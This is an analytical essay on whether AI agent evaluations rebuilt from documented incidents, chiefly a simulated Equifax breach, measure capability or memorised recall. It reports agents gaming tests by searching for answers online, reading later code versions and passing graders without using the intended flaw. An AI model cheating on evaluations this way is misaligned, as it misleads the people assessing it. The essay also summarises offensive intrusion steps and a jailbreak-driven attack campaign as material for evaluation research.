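# Do agent evaluations built from well-documented past incidents measure capability or recall?

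## Agents, incident records and the tests rebuilt from them

In an agent evaluation, an AI model uses tools in a computer environment over many steps and is scored on the result. The model might type a command into a terminal, read the output, open a file, change a line of code and try again. Unlike in a written quiz, where the model answers once, its actions affect what it sees next. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), give debugging software and uncovering security vulnerabilities as examples of tasks in these evaluations.

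Many agent evaluations recreate a past incident, such as a data breach, a disclosed software flaw or a fixed bug. Evaluators rebuild the computers or code involved and ask the agent to carry out the attack, investigate it or repair the fault. To do this, they rely on the incident record, meaning everything published about the event, from news stories and forensic write-ups to the corrected code itself. But language models learn from published text, so the agent may already have learned from the record of the case it is tested on. A high score may reflect general ability, which is the capacity to succeed on cases of the same kind whose records the model has not seen. It may also reflect recall, which is using what the model learned about this particular case to reach the answer. Often both could contribute, and evaluators cannot separate them using the score alone.

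Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses "task" for a single test with its success criteria, "trial" for one attempt at it, "grader" for the logic that scores the attempt, and "transcript" for the complete log of what the agent did. Evaluators run several trials of each task because a model's output varies from run to run. The transcript matters most here because, unlike the score, it can show how an agent reached an answer.

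### From record to test

Most published tests of this sort fall into four types. In a simulated breach, the agent attacks a copy of a network that real intruders once broke into. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), for example, simulates the 2017 Equifax breach. In flaw reproduction, the agent gets the code of a program with a recorded vulnerability and must produce an input that triggers it. This is the main task in *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). In incident investigation, the agent must work out from logs and files what happened after an attack has taken place, as in *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) and *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In bug repair, the agent must fix a reported fault in a program.

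In every family, the builders of an incident-based environment (a test environment rebuilt from the record of a real event) first read the record to establish which machines and programs were involved, what was wrong with them and how one step led to the next. Then they recreate the systems, usually as virtual machines or containers, which are isolated software stand-ins for a computer. They install the same faulty versions of the programs and add substitutes for whatever was at stake, such as files of invented customer data.

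How closely a test environment copies an incident depends on the record. Singer and colleagues used a long official report on the Equifax breach to reproduce the network's layout, services and flaws, guessing where the report left a gap. Their environment based on the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline operator, is a looser copy. They cite a news explainer for it, mix in features of other attacks on industrial systems, and describe the result as "inspired by" the event.

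Next the builders set a goal that a program can verify, such as copying the planted files out of the network or gaining control of a particular machine. If the goal is to trigger a software flaw, evaluators run the agent's input on the unrepaired and repaired versions of the program. A crash on only the unrepaired version shows that the input triggered that flaw and no other. Investigation is harder to grade because the agent submits a written report, so in SecRespond, Wang and colleagues have language models mark the report against a checklist that security experts wrote.

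Simulated breaches usually take place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where people or agents practise attack or defence. A range can be familiar to a model even if it doesn't copy a particular event. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), for example, lists the public websites VulnHub and GitHub as sources of its ranges.

### Why evaluators start from real events

The usual alternative is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a security puzzle that the player solves by finding a hidden string, the flag. Wang and colleagues, who built CyberGym, object that CTF designers work in idealised settings and often miss the complexity of real software. Begimher and colleagues similarly argue that a real investigation has no flag, only incomplete evidence mixed in with harmless activity, and that purely synthetic scenarios risk oversimplifying it. Both teams were arguing for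 their own benchmarks, but the point is hard to dispute. A puzzle designer would be unlikely to think of a detail that the House Oversight Committee highlighted in *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018): Equifax had let a security certificate lapse for 19 months, which left the company unable to see its own data leaving.

A real event also comes with a solution. Someone got in or fixed the bug, so evaluators know the task is possible and have a reference to grade against. Evaluators who invent tasks have to check that they can be solved. When Singer and colleagues generated 30 artificial networks to go with their hand-built ones, they had to write a separate program to confirm that each network contained a route to every goal. Records of real flaws are also plentiful. OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated service for testing open-source software, has found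 more than 13,000 vulnerabilities, and for each one it stores an input that triggers the flaw and checks whether it has been fixed.

Tests built from past incidents also have a clear connection to harm. The Equifax breach exposed the personal data of 148 million people by the committee's count, more than half of American adults, and a policymaker can easily see why it would matter if an AI agent could repeat it. Evaluators can also match a whole set of tests to the harm that actually occurs. For SecRespond, Wang and colleagues chose scenarios to mirror the pattern of attacks in 372 real cloud computers that intruders had compromised.

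All of these advantages depend on a written record of the incident, and most builders use public records. The realistic detail is available because an investigator described it, and the solution is known because someone released it. People also write more about incidents that did more harm, so the incidents that evaluators most want to rebuild tend to be the ones a model has had the most chance to learn. Anthropic described the networks in the *Incalmo* work as more realistic than earlier tests, but also noted that the attacks relied on known vulnerabilities.

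Memorisation can inflate scores more as a benchmark ages. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a fictional benchmark released in 2024. By 2026, developers have patched most of its flaws and detailed write-ups have appeared, so an agent trained that year scores much higher because it has memorised the fixes. This thought experiment doesn't measure the size of the effect, but it shows why a rising score on a fixed set of old cases is not enough evidence of rising ability on its own.

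### What each kind of record gives away

Security companies and investigators publish threat reports to explain, step by step, how an intrusion unfolded. In the Equifax case, the intruders entered through web servers, found a file of unprotected passwords, used them to reach databases and copied the data out. An agent that has learned this sequence can skip much of the exploring that made the original attack slow, because it has a reason to look for the password file before it sees any sign of one on the network.

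CVE is the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, each with its own number. The flaw that let intruders into Equifax is CVE-2017-5638, in a web program called Apache Struts. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, every entry must name an affected product, give the type of flaw, describe it in prose and link to at least one public reference. It should also list the repaired versions. It need not include a working demonstration, and often there is none, so a reader may know what is broken without knowing how to trigger it.

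The same rules require each entry to have a public reference that appears before it or with it, and the entry may not be the first disclosure of the flaw. The CVE Program also wants references that people can read without registering, and it encourages the bodies that issue the numbers to consider archiving them. This policy is sensible for defenders, but it also means that anyone who gathers training text from the web will find at least two easily accessible documents about each catalogued flaw.

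A patch is a change to the code that repairs a flaw. Comparing the old and new versions shows which lines the developers changed, and attackers have long studied patches for this reason. In CyberGym's optional settings, the agent can receive parts of the record in addition to the code, first a description of the flaw, then a trace of where the program crashed, then the patch.

Post-mortems explain causes. The US Government Accountability Office, in *Data Protection* (2018), reported four factors behind the Equifax breach: failures in identifying the flaw, detecting the intrusion, separating the databases and governing the data. A House committee spent 14 months on its own inquiry and reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2018), in *Congressional Report on the 2017 Equifax Data Breach*, praised the House report for both its timeline and its analysis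 of root causes.

After a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition, players often publish walkthroughs that give every step from the opening screen to the flag. A model that has learned a challenge's walkthrough can recall the solution instead of working it out. Singer and colleagues suspect that some of the success of language models on CTFs comes from solutions in their training data.

The usefulness of these documents depends on the agent's task. If the agent must repair a bug, the old patch is the full answer. If it must trigger the same bug, the patch shows where to look, but the agent still has to construct an input that reaches it. Similarly, a post-mortem provides nearly all the answers for an investigation, but only strong hints for an attack.

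### What a model may have learned, and when

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text and code, much of it from the public web. Training adjusts the model's numerical settings until it predicts that material well. The model does not keep a searchable copy, but it may be able to reproduce some passages exactly. Training contamination occurs when this material includes a test case or its solution. Solution contamination occurs when the agent obtains information about the solution during the test, for instance by searching the web or finding a leftover file. CAISI points out that this can happen even when the test is newer than the model.

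A model's training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, its training data contains little or nothing. Incidents are hard to sort into those before the cutoff and those after, because an incident rarely has a single date. The Struts flaw became public about two months before the attack on Equifax. The company announced the breach in September 2017, and the GAO and House reports followed in August and December 2018. The training data of a model with a cutoff at the start of 2018 would cover the flaw and news of the breach, but neither official report. Rebuilding an incident as a test can add to its record again. Singer and colleagues released their test networks as open-source code and expect that developers may train on them.

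A model's failure to recite a document is weak evidence that it learned nothing from it, because models can retain facts as well as exact wording. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives examples of both. When prompted about an old fix to Astropy, a software library for astronomers, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced word for word a programmer's comment that the fix had deleted, which is strong evidence that the text was in its training data. GPT-5.2, while working on a bug in the web framework Django, noted in its reasoning that a certain parameter had probably arrived around version 4.1 or 4.2. It quoted no text, but knowing about the parameter was useful because the hidden tests required it and the task description did not explicitly ask for it. OpenAI compares the situation to students seeing an exam's problems and solutions beforehand. They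 may not have memorised the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them.

Human experts are also good partly because they know past cases, so recall and ability have to be distinguished carefully. Real attackers often use known flaws, and an agent that recognises the Struts flaw on an unfamiliar network has a skill it can use elsewhere, whereas knowing that Equifax kept passwords in a file on a web server helps only with Equifax. But if the whole task is to reproduce the Struts flaw, knowing about that flaw counts as recall too.

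### Why bug repair supplies much of the evidence

A fixed software bug leaves a trail similar to that of a data breach, with a report of the fault, a diagnosis and a public repair. SWE-bench, the best-known repair test, dates from 2023 and draws its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs a report of a fault with the code change that resolved it. The agent sees the report and the project as it stood before the repair, but not the tests used to check its work. Some of these tests fail until the fault is fixed, and others check that the repair has broken nothing else. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which developers then widely used to report progress.

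That popularity gave researchers a reason to look hard for contamination, and the format makes it easy to check. Every problem has a gold patch, the human-written fix that serves as the reference solution, so researchers can compare a model's output with an exact text. The date of the fix is also recorded. Breaches have no single reference text, because several reports describe the same intrusion in different words and none of them gives the one correct sequence of commands. Studies of bug repair can therefore show that recall affects scores and how it does so, but the size of the effect may not be the same for a simulated breach.

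The grader can favor an agent that remembers the original fix. SWE-bench's hidden tests come from the original code change, and some pass only if a solution matches details that the change's author happened to choose. OpenAI gives the example of a problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, in which the tests import a function named "get_annotation" that the problem description never mentions. An agent can repair the fault correctly and still fail because it gave its function a different name, while one that remembers the original fix can use the expected name.

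## What a success could show: the simulated Equifax breach

A simulated breach has no gold patch to compare with the agent's work, so a reader has to judge from the score, the description of the network and any part of the transcript the evaluators publish. All three are available for the simulated Equifax breach. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could complete the simulation using only standard tools, while earlier Claude models had needed a special toolkit. The agent had a command line on a machine running Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with common security-testing programs.

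Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. On 5 of the 9 ranges Anthropic tried, it made no meaningful progress without the toolkit. Anthropic lists both figures as caveats, along with the facts that the network had no active defenders and that the flaw dates from 2017 and is well documented. Later models have beaten much harder ranges, so these figures don't show what AI can do now. But a similar success by a stronger model would raise the same problem of interpretation.

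### What the agent did and how much it took

In the excerpts Anthropic published, the agent's attack closely follows the original breach. The agent scanned the company's outward-facing machines and within about two minutes identified a program built on Apache Struts. It named CVE-2017-5638, the flaw that Equifax's intruders had used, and wrote "This is my entry point!" It then built a working exploit, an input that turns a flaw into control over the machine. On the web server it found login details for the databases behind it, and it used the server as a relay to copy files out of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model with the same tools, never reached the company's network. It searched the files on its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted and stopped.

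Anthropic's two accounts of the result differ on how much data Sonnet 4.5 took. The announcement, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, says the model took "all of the (simulated) personal information". The more detailed comparison of the models lists "2+ database files" for Sonnet 4.5 and 48 for Sonnet 3.5 with the toolkit. The network contains 48 databases. The accounts could both be true, for instance if the agent took all the data in one trial and the comparison describes another, but Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The safe reading is that the agent took at least two files.

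The difference between stealing two databases and stealing all 48 matters a lot for estimating harm, but less for separating recall from ability. One file on the web server holds the login details for every database, so after the first theft the agent only has to repeat the same steps. Taking all 48 mainly shows persistence, which earlier models often lacked. Singer and colleagues, who built the simulation, found that models frequently reached one goal and then stopped.

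### "From scratch" or "reproduction"

Anthropic writes in its step-by-step comparison that Sonnet 4.5 built the exploit "from scratch", but writes in its summary that the success involved "instant recognition of a known vulnerability and reproduction of a preexisting exploit".

These descriptions support different conclusions. If the agent worked out the exploit from an understanding of how Struts handles its input, that understanding should also help with other flaws, including some for which nobody has published an exploit. If the agent instead reproduced an exploit from its training data, the success carries over to machines that still have this flaw, and perhaps to other flaws with widely copied exploits. But it is little evidence that the agent could exploit a new flaw.

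The two are consistent on a charitable reading, in which Anthropic means that Sonnet 4.5 worked from scratch compared with a model whose toolkit supplied a ready-made exploit. But a model could write out an exploit from memory without having devised it. Anthropic goes further than this reading allows when it writes that the exploit "demonstrates integrated knowledge of the vulnerability mechanics".

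The available evidence leans towards recall. In its announcement, Anthropic stresses that the model wrote its exploit without looking anything up or iterating. Anthropic presents this as a sign of skill, but recall would look the same. The exploit is long and fiddly, and someone deriving it would normally expect a few failed attempts. Anthropic did not publish a comparison between the agent's exploit and those already in circulation, which might have settled the question.

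Singer and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4, the predecessor of Sonnet 4.5, wrote a faulty exploit for the same flaw. It may have understood Struts less well or remembered the text less accurately. A newer model can therefore beat an older one partly by remembering better, and a rising score on this range would not distinguish better memory from better understanding.

The later steps are harder to explain as copying. To get data out of the databases, the agent had to combine its access to the web server with the addresses and login details it found there. No report on Equifax contains those details, because Singer and colleagues made them up for the simulation.

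### The benchmark behind the simulation

The network is one of 40 simulated networks in MHBench, from Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic. The Equifax copy has 50 machines. Two web servers with the Struts flaw sit in front of 48 databases of invented customer records, which are the attacker's targets. One of the web servers, chosen at random, holds the file of login details.

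They also built Incalmo, the toolkit that earlier models needed. A model using Incalmo states an aim, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and the toolkit translates it into commands. For break-ins, the toolkit uses a small library that pairs known flaws with exploits, so a model can exploit the Struts flaw even if the flaw was absent from its training data.

In the first round of tests, on the ten hand-built networks, all six models took at least some data from the Equifax network when they had Incalmo, and four took all of the data. These runs depend less on the model's memory of the flaw because the toolkit supplied that part, but this means the toolkit's library contains part of the answer. Anthropic acknowledged that some of the tooling in Incalmo was built with these scenarios in mind and that an attacker would need new tools for real networks.

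The best system without the toolkit in the 40-network version, which Singer and colleagues call ExpertPromptShell, succeeded in only 3 networks, even though they counted a network as a success if the system obtained any one of its targets in any trial. The Equifax network was one of the three, and there the system took data from one of 48 databases.

In one experiment, Singer and colleagues replaced Incalmo's high-level aims with 19 small ready-made actions, one of which exploited the Struts flaw. No model reached a single goal in any of the ten networks. These were models from 2024, and stronger ones would presumably do better. But they failed even though they had been given the exploit, which counts against the idea that an agent can pass this test just by remembering how to break into the network.

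### Is the Equifax network famous or just easy?

ExpertPromptShell did best on two networks, the Equifax copy and the 4-Layer Chain. The model may have done well on the Equifax copy because it had read so much about the breach, or because the network was easy. If the network was easy, the model would have done as well on an equally simple one that nobody had heard of.

Knowing about the Equifax breach evidently wasn't enough for models in the benchmark's early tests to carry out the simulated attack. Singer and colleagues divided the attack into 246 states, such as having control of a server or having found a password. In the first round of tests, four models that reached more than 99% of these states with Incalmo reached only 0.8% without it, or about two. A later version of the paper added Claude Sonnet 3.7, which took 11 of 25 files from the 4-Layer Chain but nothing from Equifax. The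 breach was already famous, and all of these models came out years after the official reports on it.

The 4-Layer Chain is also not based on a famous incident. Its 25 machines each hold the login details for another, and its layout comes from academic work on deceiving attackers. Yet it was the only network where models without the toolkit made progress from the start. Like the Equifax copy, it requires repeating a few kinds of step many times. In both networks, an attacker can reach the data without first gaining administrator rights on a machine, which several of MHBench's other networks require.

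Results on a network called Dumbbell A give some support to the idea that Equifax's fame helped. The network has 15 web servers and 15 databases. The web servers have the same Struts flaw, and each holds the login details for one database. The attack is nearly the same as the Equifax one but has no connection to that breach. If anything, the first theft should be easier, because every web server holds a usable login. If ease alone explained the Equifax result, ExpertPromptShell should have done at least as well on Dumbbell A, but Singer and colleagues name Equifax and the 4-Layer Chain as its best results. Still, the comparison rests on one stolen database, which could be the result of a lucky trial.

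Singer and colleagues don't mention Equifax in the instructions they print for Incalmo. They tell the model that it is testing a network for a cybersecurity exercise and that there may be critical data to take, and they give it a range of addresses. The machines have names like "database-0". For the Sonnet 4.5 runs, Anthropic quotes the agent's commands and some of its remarks but not its instructions. In those remarks, the agent names the program and the flaw but not Equifax. The program was Struts Showcase, a sample application that comes with Struts, and it looks nothing like the credit-dispute portal through which intruders entered Equifax.

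The excerpts don't show how the agent identified Struts. The scan result that Anthropic prints identifies only Apache Tomcat, a general-purpose web server that can host many different programs, but in its next quoted remark the agent says it is looking at Struts Showcase. It may have opened the page in between and read the name there, or it may have guessed Struts from Tomcat alone, in which case the guess may well have come from its memory of famous breaches. A full transcript would show which it did.

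On balance, the ease of the simulated breach explains more of the result than Equifax's fame does. Separately, the flaw itself, CVE-2017-5638, is one of the most written-about in the catalogue, largely because of Equifax, and Sonnet 4.5's training clearly covered it well.

### What "it remembered" can mean

People who say that an agent "just remembered" a case may mean different things. The table lists four possible meanings, with an example of each from the simulation.

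| What the agent draws on | Example in the Equifax simulation | Where else it would help | Would a human expert use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case's story | Expecting a password file on the web server because Equifax kept one there | Only in copies of Equifax's network | Only after recognising which breach the test copies |
| The particular flaw | Knowing CVE-2017-5638 and an exploit for it | Any network that still runs the flawed version of Struts | Yes, from memory or by looking it up |
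| The general technique | Using a captured web server as a relay to the databases | Most networks that keep databases behind web servers | Yes |
| Ordinary expertise | Scanning before attacking, and reading the results correctly | Almost everywhere | Yes |

People normally count general technique and ordinary expertise as ability, even though a model learned them from text, because human experts also learned them from text, along with practice. People disagree about whether knowledge of the particular flaw counts too. A professional tester who spotted an old version of Struts would think of this flaw at once, and nobody would accuse the tester of cheating.

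The published excerpts show the agent using the flaw, the technique and ordinary expertise, but not the story of the breach. The step that most resembles the story is finding the login details, but these were where SSH, a common program for logging in to remote machines, normally keeps its settings. Most testers would look there on any web server they had captured. The agent may have remembered what happened at Equifax, but it didn't need that knowledge to do what the excerpts show.

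By contrast, the agent in *Automation-Exploit* (2026) does rely on the story. The paper describes a system that attacks practice machines, including a well-known one named after the television series *Mr. Robot*. The agent got past that machine's login with a list of guesses that came from its training, were based on the challenge's lore, and would be useless on any other machine.

An agent could also remember the test itself, because the public code repository from Singer and colleagues contains the files for building the Equifax simulation. A model trained on those files could know the simulation's layout without knowing anything about the real breach. How likely this is for Sonnet 4.5 is hard to say. *AEGIS* (2026), a study of planning attack routes for cyber defence exercises, reports that MHBench was not yet public at the time of the study's tests of existing tools, including two that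 ran on Sonnet 4.5.

### From this network to an unrecorded one

Almost nobody cares whether an AI model can break into a copy of Equifax's 2017 network for its own sake. The result is interesting because of what it suggests about other networks. Anthropic had already used the simulation this way in Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), where it appears among the signs that AI's effect on cybersecurity had reached an inflection point. Written out in full, the inference from this success to success on an unrecorded case has four premises:

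1. The agent reached the goal in the simulation.
2. It got there by its own work, without a toolkit, prompt or leftover file that supplied the solution.
3. The knowledge it relied on would also apply to the unrecorded case.
4. The unrecorded case is no harder in other ways.

If all four are true, the agent should succeed on the unrecorded case about as often as it did here.

The first premise is true if the goal is to take some of the data, but five trials are too few to make "about as often" precise. Two successes in five are compatible with an underlying success rate from about 5% to 85%, by the standard exact method. The second premise is stronger for Sonnet 4.5 than for models that used Incalmo, because Kali's standard tools were not made for this network.

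The third premise depends on whether "unrecorded" refers to the target's network or to the flaw. If a small company runs an old version of Struts, an agent that knows CVE-2017-5638 can use it there, even if nobody has ever written about the company's network. But that knowledge doesn't help if the company's only weakness is unpublished. The agent would have to find the weakness and build an exploit for it, and the Equifax simulation tests neither skill. The simulation does provide some evidence about the steps after the break-in, such as finding login details and reaching the databases.

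The fourth premise is the weakest, and MHBench's own results are evidence against it. The Struts flaw recurs in many of its networks, so a model that knew the flaw had a way into far more than three of them. ExpertPromptShell still got nothing from 37 of the 40. Sonnet 4.5, the stronger model, similarly failed on 5 of Anthropic's 9 ranges. These failures occurred because the networks were harder or required a longer chain of different steps, and had little to do with missing records.

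Another difference is that the simulation has no defenders. This is fairly accurate for Equifax, given its lapsed security certificate, but a company with working alarms might notice the first scan.

### The case for counting recall

Many security professionals would say that it does not matter if a model relies on recall, because an attack does not have to be original to work. Equifax's intruders used a published flaw that the company had failed to patch. If an AI model can do the same thing to the next company that is slow to update its software, the harm to victims will be the same whether the model worked out the attack or remembered it.

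Recent attacks support this. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes intruders who in 2025 built a framework that split complex attacks into small technical tasks and gave them to copies of Claude, the company's own model. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* quotes a passage describing the campaign's "minimal reliance on proprietary tools or advanced exploit development". The attackers mostly combined ordinary tools, quickly and on a large scale.

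One anonymous reader of Schneier's blog took the opposite view of the Equifax result, writing that AI could now do what "script kiddies" do, an old insult for unskilled attackers who run other people's exploits, and that it would deserve attention when it found bugs on its own. But a model that recognises thousands of published flaws on sight and can be in many networks at once is not limited, as script kiddies are, by what it can follow or how many targets it can handle. Schneier thought that models were improving faster than he had expected and that this would be "a major power shift in cybersecurity".

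An evaluation that removed everything the model knew about published flaws would understate the danger, because real attackers have read about such flaws. Reporting only the average trial would also understate it, because a real attacker can run the agent again. Singer and colleagues therefore report each model's best result across trials. If the true success rate on the Equifax network were 40% and the trials were independent, an attacker with five attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

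This argument is right about the flaw, but some people wrongly extend it to the case's story. *Automation-Exploit* identifies memorised solutions as a source of bias, but classifies the guesses from the *Mr. Robot* challenge as "open-source intelligence", the term for information that an attacker gathers from public sources. Real intruders do gather such information, but about the target they are about to attack, whereas a model's memories of an old puzzle or breach concern a target that no longer exists.

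If we set the story aside, the two sides are mostly answering different questions. One is whether the model could breach a network that still has a well-known flaw. Recall of the flaw should count towards that, and the Equifax result is reasonable evidence that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes could, if nobody was defending the network. The other question is whether the model could succeed where no one has published the way in. The Equifax result is little evidence of that, because recall of the flaw should no longer count.

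Using evidence for the first answer to support the second causes confusion, and Anthropic comes close to doing this. On its comparison page, Anthropic notes that the Equifax breach came months after the flaw was disclosed and warns that AI agents could shrink this window to hours. The warning may well be correct, but in the first hours after a disclosure, no model has an exploit for the flaw in its training data. An agent would have to build one from the announcement, the patch and whatever else it could find, and a test on a flaw from 2017 can't show whether it could do that.

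A different design can distinguish capability from recall. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a simulated company network whose weaknesses come from catalogues of flaws and techniques seen in practice, including the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The network also includes three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training cutoff, and the agent received information about flaws while it was running. An agent that breaks into one of these machines has used what it was told, as a real attacker could, rather than a memorised exploit.

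Even on the question about known flaws, the Equifax example favors the model. A model that has memorized the most famous flaw of 2017 may have learned nothing useful about the many catalogued flaws that have no public exploit.

### How far one success should move the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why a success on a famous case can be worth so little. It is simplest in terms of odds. If ability has a 25% chance of being the right explanation, the odds are 1 to 3. Suppose that a model is either able, meaning it would also succeed on unrecorded cases of the same kind, or merely remembers this case. Then:

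*odds of ability after a success = odds before × (chance that an able model succeeds ÷ chance that a merely remembering model succeeds)*

The following figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real model. Suppose a capable model completes the test 90% of the time. If the public record reveals so much that a model relying only on recall completes it 80% of the time, a success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 90 ÷ 80, or about 1.1. Someone who began 25% confident that the model is capable should move to about 27%. If the record helps so little that a model relying only on recall succeeds 10% of the time, a success multiplies the odds by 9, and the same person should move to 75%.

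The able model succeeds 90% of the time in both cases. How strongly a success points to capability depends on how often a model could succeed from memory alone, and no score includes that rate. More trials on the same network would therefore help little, because they would only give a more precise estimate of how often this model succeeds.

Failures follow the same rule and can be more informative. In the example where memory is nearly enough, an able model fails 10% of the time and one that only remembers the incident fails 20% of the time. A failure therefore halves the odds that the model is able, while a success raises them by only about 12%. Sonnet 3.5's failure on the Equifax network, despite all that had been written about the breach, is fairly clear evidence of what it could not do.

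Sonnet 4.5 probably remembered its exploit and had enough skill to do the rest, a mixture that the two-way split leaves out. The formula is still useful because it identifies the missing number. For the Equifax simulation, the early failures suggest that a model that knows only the story of the breach would rarely succeed. A model that has also memorized the exploit would do better, but Anthropic's five trials can't show how much better.

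## Checking what the agent could have read or looked up

To estimate how often a model could succeed from memory alone, a reader needs to know how much of the incident record the model could have seen. The model may have learned from it in training, or the agent may have looked it up during the test. The builders of the environment may also have left traces of the solution inside it, such as a later version of the code the agent is supposed to fix.

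These routes differ in whether they help outside the test. What a model learned in training is available wherever people use it. Looking up a solution also works for real attackers if somebody has published one, but traces in the test environment help only in that environment.

### Training, and what a cutoff date rules out

The quickest check is whether the incident happened after the model's training cutoff, in which case the model was presumably not trained on accounts of it. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this check is less reliable than it seems, at least for code.

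Most developers don't publish their training data, so Wu and colleagues had to infer what was in it from the text that models produce. The simplest method would be to have a model fix an old bug and compare its answer with the gold patch. But a model can work out the same fix from the bug report, and a model that remembers the fix can write it differently. BenchChecker, their detection tool, therefore works in two steps:

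1. It estimates whether the model trained on the project at all. It picks pieces of code that recur in the project and contain a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess from context. It gives the model the code leading up to that word and counts how often the model supplies it. If the model does so much more often than it would for unfamiliar projects, it probably trained on this one.
2. It checks whether the fix was in the project's code at the training cutoff. Developers tend to train on recent copies of projects, so a fix that was still there at the cutoff was probably in the training data.

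Wu and colleagues tried this on three open models whose training data is public. Across six bug-repair benchmarks, the tool ranked a contaminated task above a clean one roughly 90% of the time, while older methods did little better than chance.

Wu and colleagues then tested 580 code repositories created in the last three months of 2023, almost entirely after the reported cutoffs of three older models, including GPT-4o. The first step of BenchChecker found strong signs of memorisation in 68 to 82 of them, depending on the model. The paper calls this approximately 15%, but the counts come to between 12% and 14%, and the threshold could flag up to 5% of unfamiliar repositories by chance. The rest were flagged because new repositories contain old code. For example, BenchChecker flagged a collection of Java teaching projects for all three models, and a project with the same name and similar content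 had been on GitHub since 2018.

A breach that happened last month may have started with a nine-year-old flaw that the model may know very well.

BenchChecker also gives a rough idea of how much exposure matters. Wu and colleagues removed the tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose fixes each model had probably seen, which left 149 or 174 of the 500. The success rates of the ten best leaderboard entries fell by 5% to 12% of their original value, and by 20% or more on tasks that would take a person one to four hours. The second figure is uncertain because only 21 or 25 of these longer tasks remained, so one or two more successes would have erased most of the drop. The remaining tasks may also be unusual, since developers later removed or rewrote the fixes for many of them.

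Seeing a fix doesn't guarantee success. Wu and colleagues found 30 tasks that all ten entries failed even though the models had probably seen the fix. In 16 of them, the agents couldn't find the right place in the code. BenchChecker compares code, so it doesn't cover bug reports or discussions written in prose. It would miss most of the relevant record of a breach like Equifax's, because most of that record is prose.

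### Looking up the answer during the test

An agent with internet access can find an incident record that its model never trained on. In late 2025, CAISI searched the logs of its own past evaluations for this and other kinds of cheating. Hamin and Edelman define cheating as solving a task in a way that undermines what the test is supposed to measure, so an agent can cheat without breaking any rule it was aware of.

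CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how three language models reviewed each transcript because there were too many for people to read. The models received the transcript, the score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that test. Each model rated its confidence in any suspected cheating from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating had apparently led to success.

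The table shows the results most relevant to past incidents. Cybench consists of challenges from past CTF competitions for humans. In CVE-Bench, the agent has to exploit a given vulnerability on a server. CAISI uses its own version of the benchmark, which includes some private tasks.

| Test | Tasks | What the agent did instead of the task | Where CAISI found it | Share of all logs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
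| Cybench | 40 | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | Three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Read a later version of the code | Two cases for o3 | 0.1% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | 15 | Caused the required effect without using the flaw | Several tasks, with five models including Opus 4 and o3 | 4.8% |

CAISI cautions that these numbers come from logs it had collected for other purposes, so the models and the number of attempts differ from test to test, and that its tool may have missed cases. It also notes that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. For example, every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded.

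The small shares suggest that look-up did little to inflate these scores, but they don't show that look-up is rare in general. GPT-5 found flags online more often than the older o3 did, and the other models never found any. More recently, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked sometimes attempted to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* lists searching the internet for solutions among the common methods.

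Looking up answers can also raise scores a lot when the agent has a good search tool and the answers are easy to find. *CTFusion* (2026) reports that an agent solved 12.59% of an older set of CTF challenges without web search and 24.07% with it. Some of that gain could be legitimate, since human players read documentation too, but the logs contained 71 attempts at cheating. In 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in 8 it used a public walkthrough. One source was a software package that contained every flag in the benchmark. By contrast, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, report inflation of up to 4% for agents answering medical questions.

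*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes the same 71 cases as "memorization events", which confuses memorisation with copying. The agents were copying from outside sources, which a model with no memory of the challenges could also have done. The distinction matters because cutting off the internet would stop the copying but would not affect memorisation.

CAISI found a different problem with CVE-Bench. One task required the agent to use a particular flaw to send a server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with data until it stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server had gone down, so it recorded a success. Because the agent didn't use the flaw, that success isn't evidence that it remembered the flaw or could exploit it. Successes like this were far more common than look-up in CAISI's logs, so it makes sense to check that the agent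 did the task before asking whether it remembered the case or worked it out.

### Searching only the past

Evaluators could let an agent search the web but hide anything published after a certain date. This is appealing for incident-based tests because a real investigator can search the web but can't read the post-mortem of an incident that is still under way. Researchers already do this in backtesting, where they score forecasts of events whose outcomes they know. They often rely on the date filters in ordinary search engines.

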